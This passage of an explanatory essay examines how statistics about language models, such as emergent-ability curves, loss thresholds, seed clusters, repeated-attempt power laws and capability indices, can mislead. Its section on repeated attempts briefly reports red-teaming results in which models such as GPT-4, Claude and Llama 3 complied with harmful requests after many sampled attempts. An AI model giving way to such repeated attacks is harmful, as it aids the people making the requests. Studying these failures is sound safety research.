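The argument does well on the five tests as an explanation of the shape of an accuracy curve. Researchers can measure accuracy per token separately from accuracy on whole answers. When they change the length or the metric, the curve changes as predicted, and the effect appears in both arithmetic and image tasks. The image classifiers serve as a control, since the curve jumps only under the stricter scoring. However, the argument assumes the improvement per token, so it doesn't explain why a larger model gets more digits right.

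It also doesn't establish that such abilities are mere sums over parts. In an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Schaeffer says there is no evidence that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts. But smooth progress isn't evidence against emergence, at least in Wimsatt's sense. Even if an exclusive-or network improved gradually throughout training, what it computes would still depend on how its weights are arranged. The paper is more cautious, saying that language models may well have emergent abilities and that only some of those claimed so far appear to come from the researchers' analysis.

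A smoother metric isn't always better. A bank, for example, can't use a total with one wrong digit. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly on a pass-or-fail metric but gradually on a finer one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* argues that one has to consider both a metric's mathematical form and what it means for mastery of the task. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, the same ability can be emergent when a bank marks each total right or wrong, but not when a researcher counts the correct digits.

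### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the argument fully ruled out emergence. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give some of the best evidence for that view in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They then plotted test scores against pre-training loss, the average loss on the training text, instead of model size.

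On eight of the 12 datasets that Du and colleagues used, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, two of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, the models did no better than guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then their scores gradually rose. For the exam questions, the researchers repeated the analysis with two continuous metrics: the probability that the model gave the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. The turning point remained with both metrics.

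The Brier score did improve before the loss reached 2.2, but this didn't mean the models had become better at answering the questions. If each option is correct equally often, a model that gives option A a probability of 0.7 on every question, and the other three options 0.1 each, does no better than chance. Its average Brier score is 1.02, where lower is better. If the model only becomes less confident, and gives every option 0.25, its score improves to 0.75. A continuous metric can therefore improve smoothly when the ability doesn't improve at all. This might have affected some of Schaeffer and colleagues' results too, because they used the Brier score to show that jumps in the performance of LaMDA, a language model from Google, disappeared.

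The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Du and colleagues found that performance climbs gradually after a bend in the curve, rather than leaping from failure to success. This is compatible with smooth improvement per token beyond the bend, but extending the flat part of the curve would still fail to predict a model's exam results. The evidence for the bend's location comes mainly from successive stages in the training of three models. The 28 smaller models in a second experiment scored close to chance on all four datasets.

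Pre-training loss explains the scores well within these experiments. Researchers can measure it without giving the model an exam, so it passes the independence test. They can also lower it in different ways, such as by enlarging the model or training it on more text, and models with the same loss had nearly the same scores however they reached it. The loss therefore comes close to screening off model size, and it avoids the ambiguity of averages over activations. It does worse on transfer, because losses on different collections of text, or with different ways of dividing text into tokens, aren't directly comparable. The average also doesn't explain why exam questions become answerable at a loss of 2.2 and not at 2.5.

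*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous statistics at the same time, including word length and vocabulary, and interprets them as a real reorganisation of the model. But when a model starts to write whole words instead of fragments, its word lengths and vocabulary will probably change together, so agreement between these two statistics is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated measurements would be.

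A claimed jump should survive more checks than a change of metric. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends looking at separate subsets of the test, rewording the prompts, and looking for a mechanism inside the model. For three-digit addition, one might score sums with and without carrying separately. If models learned to carry at a particular size, scores would jump at that size on the sums that need carrying but not on the rest.

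### Smooth curves made of sudden gains

The opposite error is also possible, since a smooth average can consist entirely of jumps. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Eric Michaud, Ziming Liu and colleagues proposed that scaling laws arise this way. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of many separate pieces, called quanta, which it either has or lacks. One piece might be how to continue a numbered list, and another the capital of Mongolia. In their account, models learn the most frequently useful pieces first, and larger models have room for more pieces.

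The smooth curve then follows from how often text calls for each piece. Suppose the k-th most useful piece is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k², and every piece a model lacks costs it the same amount of loss each time. After the model has learned n pieces, the avoidable loss that remains is proportional to

1/(n + 1)² + 1/(n + 2)² + 1/(n + 3)² + …

which is about 1/n. Learning ten times as many pieces cuts this loss to about a tenth, so a power law emerges, although each piece arrives all at once. The hundredth piece lowers the loss by only 1/10,000 on this scale, far too little to notice on a graph. With frequencies proportional to 1/k^(α + 1), the remaining loss falls as n^(−α).

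Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial dataset of many small puzzles, some much more common than others. The network learned individual puzzles abruptly, while its average loss followed a power law. The evidence from language models was mixed. As models grew, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at a particular size, but the loss on others declined gradually. The researchers suggested that predicting the tokens that improved gradually draws on many pieces of knowledge at once.

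In the artificial data, the explanation passes the independence test because the researchers set the frequencies themselves, and they can intervene by choosing different ones. For ordinary text, nobody has a list of quanta to count, and frequencies inferred from the loss curve only restate the curve. The model also replaces one power law with another, and it doesn't explain why useful pieces of knowledge should have frequencies of this form. Schaeffer and colleagues call it a very interesting hypothesis that deserves more study. It is a serious rival to their own, because a model could not do a task that needs several pieces at once until it had all of them.

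Training curves can hide sudden gains in the same way. To find them, Sara Kangaslahti, Elan Rosenfeld and Naomi Saphra split each change in the loss into contributions from different directions in weight space (*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, 2025). They then grouped training examples whose loss changed along the same direction at the same time. This separates changes that would otherwise cancel. For example, if one change in the weights lowers the loss on some examples by 0.3 while another raises it by 0.3, the loss on those examples stays flat. The groups they found in arithmetic and natural language corresponded to skills that people could recognise.

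Given this finding, it isn't safe to infer from a smooth loss curve that a model learns gradually. But a search through many directions and possible groups of examples will also turn up some changes that look sudden by chance, as in the dead salmon study. The evidence is therefore stronger when researchers know beforehand which skills a task requires, as in arithmetic, than when they name a group after looking at it.

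### Two clusters of training runs behind one mean

Averages over training runs are also a problem. Developers usually train one model of each size, so a graph of performance against size shows only one run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on two tasks, with 200 seeds per size for one and 250 for the other. In the first task, the transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers tested them on 40-digit numbers.

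At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that handled the longer sums well and one that mostly failed. As the transformers grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once successes outnumbered failures. Someone who trained one model of each size might see a sudden jump or a nearly straight line, depending on the random seeds.

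Zhao and colleagues still found the clusters when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in the answer, so pass-or-fail scoring did not produce them. This counts against the claim that a better metric always turns jumps into smooth curves. Their results also count against the view that an ability becomes available at the size where it first shows up on a graph. Some addition runs succeeded as soon as the transformers had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded.

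Training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so the researchers imitated this with two Qwen models. They gave the last attention layer and the output layer new random weights, then continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some of the 80 copies of the half-billion-parameter model scored near 0% and the rest scored 25% or more. All the copies of the other model, which was three times as large, scored around 25% or better.

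A score of 0% is worse than the 25% expected from guessing. The failing copies hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format at all. The clusters in this experiment therefore differ mainly in whether a model answers in the required format, and only secondarily in how much it knows. Giving the last layers new random weights may also produce less variety than training from scratch, or a different kind.

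Experiments with English questions show more clearly how a mean can hide differences between runs. Small transformers had to turn statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front and gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training questions fitted both rules, and the test contained only sentences that distinguish them. Three-layer transformers mostly scored around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer transformers scored 100%, but some scored 0%. If seven of ten runs score 100% and three score 0%, their mean is also 70%, although no run scores close to that.

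A mean can even fall while the successful runs get better, if fewer runs succeed. On a counting task, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the transformers became wider, but the accuracy of the successful runs rose throughout. The initial fall in the average therefore doesn't show that wider networks count less well. Suppose the share of successful runs falls from 60% to 40% while their accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. If failed runs score zero, the mean falls from 48% to 36%.

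The share of successful runs explains why graphs based on single runs jump at unpredictable places. It doesn't explain why a particular run succeeded, because researchers calculate it by counting successes, so it fails the independence test for that purpose. The size of the network and the composition of its data are better explanations, because changing them shifted the share and researchers could set both before training. To find out what happens in the successful runs but not in others with the same settings, researchers would have to look inside the networks.

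### Why repeated attempts follow a power law

Pooling can also give an average a mathematical form that none of its members has. Researchers often let a model attempt a problem many times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. Earlier work had found that the average success rate over a set of problems then approaches 100% by a power law in the number of attempts, k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that this is puzzling. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails every time is

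(1 − p)^k

which shrinks exponentially, and so much faster than any power law.

Using 128 mathematical problems and a family of models called Pythia, they confirmed that the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, while the average followed a power law. The same happened with 159 harmful requests to models such as GPT-4 and Claude, where an attempt counted as a success if the model complied.

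This happens because problems differ in difficulty. If the chance of success on one attempt is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of problems, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1).

| Attempts | Failure on one problem with p = 0.5 | Average failure over the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 99 | about 10⁻³⁰ | 1% |

After many attempts, nearly all the remaining failures come from a few extremely hard problems. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the number of problems with a tiny chance of success p varies as p^(b − 1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. The even spread in the table is the case b = 1.

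Attackers' success against one model in the earlier data, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, rose faster than a power law. The theory explains this exception, because every harmful request succeeded against this model within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no extremely hard requests to slow the rise in the average success rate.

This is a good example of one statistic explaining another without restating it, because one can estimate the spread of difficulty from how often separate attempts succeed, before working out what happens over many attempts. One can also use the theory to predict what would happen with different problems. If one removed every problem with p below 0.1 from the evenly spread set, the average failure rate after 99 attempts would drop from 1% to about 3 in ten million. The approach works for harmful requests as well as mathematics, and it improves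 forecasts. On artificial data with a known exponent, fitting the spread of difficulty gave about a tenth of the relative error of the usual method, which fits a line to the averages.

We can therefore learn a good deal about the set of problems from the power law, but little about how a model solves any of them. Each attempt at a problem is as likely to succeed as the one before, so the smooth curve does not show the model gradually working its way towards an answer. The power law also leaves unexplained why the model has a one in a million chance on one problem and an even chance on another.

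### One general ability or a thousand small ones

Evaluators often go a step further and combine the scores from many tests into one number for a model's general ability. Psychologists have argued about such numbers for more than a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that they differed in a general ability, g. On his account, a person's standardised score on test i is

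xᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ

where λᵢ, the test's loading, measures how strongly the score depends on g, and eᵢ is whatever is specific to that test. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between tests i and j is λᵢλⱼ.

To extract a general factor, researchers give many people the tests, calculate the correlation between every pair of tests, and look for the loadings whose products best reproduce those correlations. Suppose four tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The first two tests then correlate at 0.72 and the last two at 0.42. The first and third correlate at 0.63, and the second and fourth at 0.48. The products 0.72 × 0.42 and 0.63 × 0.48 are equal, at about 0.30. Spearman took this kind of pattern as evidence for a general ability.

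In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that one can get the pattern without any general ability. He used throws of dice to make up scores in which each test drew on a random selection of many independent causes. Suppose there are 1,000 small abilities, all unrelated, and a person's score on a test is the sum of those it uses. Let the first test use 810 of them, chosen at random, and the second 640. They will share about 518, and their correlation will be

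518 / √(810 × 640) ≈ 0.72

If the other two tests use 490 and 360 of the small abilities, they share about 176 and correlate at 0.42. All the correlations are the same as before. The loading of 0.9 now means only that the first test uses 81% of the small abilities, since 0.9² is 0.81.

Thomson's demonstration shows that the correlations can't establish whether there is a general ability. Some interventions can't either. A larger training run, for example, might raise g or slightly improve each of the thousand small abilities, and in both cases the four scores would rise in proportion to their loadings. Narrower interventions would be more informative. If ablating a small group of components lowered all the scores in proportion to their loadings, without simply damaging the whole network, a general ability would become more plausible.

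### Capability indices for language models

In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues ran a factor analysis of 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a strong general factor among 591 language models on 12 tests. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the number of factors depends partly on which tests and models researchers include.

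A general factor is less surprising among language models than among schoolchildren. The models compared may differ in size by a factor of hundreds, and larger ones tend to do better at nearly everything. Differences in size and training would then make scores on any two tests correlate, even if nothing inside a model corresponded to a general ability. The correlations could weaken or reverse among models of equal size, as with weight norms and Simpson's paradox. Public leaderboards also contain many slightly altered copies of the same few models, so a sample of hundreds provides less evidence than its size suggests.

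The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI has continued to update in 2026, applies a related idea to the leading models. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark (a standard test) a difficulty D and a slope s, and picks the values that best fit the reported scores:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

With a slope of 1, a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, 73% if its capability is 1 unit higher, and 88% if it is 2 units higher. Developers stop using old benchmarks once every model does well on them, so two models may never have been tested on the same benchmark. The method can still compare them through other models that share some benchmarks with each.

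C summarises a model's benchmark scores and should not be read as a quantity inside the model that causes them. Saying that a model did well because its capability is high is nearly circular when the same scores determined the capability. The index fails the independence test for any benchmark used to fit it. It does better on a benchmark left out of the fit, provided that other models' scores have already established that benchmark's difficulty.

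The intervention test is harder to apply, because nobody can raise the index C directly. A developer can train a model on more mathematics or on more computer code, and each might raise C by the same amount but have quite different effects on the model's physics exam score. Total cholesterol has the same problem. The index also fails the control test as evidence for a single underlying ability, since Thomson's thousand unrelated abilities would produce scores that one number fits well too.

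Epoch AI's own analysis suggests that a single capability score misses some systematic differences between models. In the 2025 essay *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for the main ways in which models' scores vary together. The largest was general capability. The second distinguished models that were good at working independently through long tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, notably Anthropic's Claude models. Two models with equal general capability can therefore differ predictably on a particular benchmark.

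Such an index can still be useful for forecasting. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto summarised about 100 public models by a few numbers of this kind. Several abilities that others had called emergent rose smoothly with these numbers, and the researchers could predict the performance of stronger models from that of weaker ones. The numbers therefore pass a version of the range test, but they don't explain what makes a model stronger.

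### Rating what each question demands

A single ability score also includes no information about a new task until some models have tried it. Lexin Zhou and colleagues tried to overcome this limitation in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), starts with the questions instead of the scores.

The researchers wrote instructions for rating a question on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning with quantities it requires and how much knowledge of the natural sciences. They then had a language model, GPT-4o, use the instructions to rate about 16,000 questions from 63 tasks. A physics problem, for example, might be rated 4 for quantitative reasoning but only 2 for knowledge.

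The researchers then looked at how 15 language models did on questions at each level. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it has an even chance of success. A model that reaches 3.5 on quantitative reasoning and 4.5 on knowledge will probably fail the physics problem and get the treaty question right, even if it has the same average score on the tests they come from.

Finally, they trained a program to predict from the ratings whether a model would answer a given question correctly. It did better than programs that used the text of the question instead of the ratings, and its advantage was greatest on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. Microsoft Research, which took part in the project, reported an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. How impressive that is depends on how often the models succeed. If a model gets 80% of questions right, a program that always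 predicts success will be 80% accurate.

An explanation of this kind refers to abilities, but it differs from a dormitive virtue because its evidence is separate from the failure it explains. "The model failed because the question demanded more quantitative reasoning than it can do" would be empty if the failure were the only evidence for the demand. Here, researchers estimate the demand from the text of the question and the ability from the model's answers to other questions, so the prediction can turn out wrong, as the independence test requires.

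That independence is weaker when the same language model rates the questions and takes the test. GPT-4o may give high ratings to questions that are difficult for it, so the ratings would partly measure its own weaknesses. Comparing its ratings with people's helps, but wouldn't catch a bias that people and GPT-4o share.

ADeLe does well on transfer because it predicts performance on tasks that weren't used to fit the program. On range, it can predict some effects of making problems harder or easier, at least within the levels it has covered. The comparison with other prediction programs is a partial control, because it shows that the scales add predictive information beyond the raw text. A stricter control would be to shuffle the ratings between questions of similar overall difficulty, which would show whether the separate scales matter or only overall difficulty does.

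The most direct intervention would be to rewrite the questions, for example by adding two calculation steps to a physics problem without requiring more knowledge, and check whether success falls only for the models whose profiles predict it. A researcher could also train a model on calculation alone and see whether its ability on that scale rises while its other abilities stay the same. If success changed in the predicted way, the scores would explain much better than an overall average does which questions a model can answer, but researchers would still have to look inside the network to find out how it answers them.
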